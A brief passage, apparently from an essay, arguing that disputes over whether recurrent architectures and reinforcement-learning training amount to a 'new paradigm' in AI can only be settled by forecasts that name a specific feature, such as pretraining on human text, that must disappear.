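Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new paradigm. Three-quarters of Kimi K3's layers are recurrent, and companies now train language models by reinforcement learning as well as by predicting text. One forecaster could call that a new paradigm, another could call it an improved version of the old one, and both would claim to have been right. A checkable forecast would have to name the feature that must disappear, such as training that begins with the imitation of human text. Such a forecast could prove LeCun, Byrnes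 or the companies betting on learning from experience wrong, though most of them could still argue that a recent model doesn't count yet.
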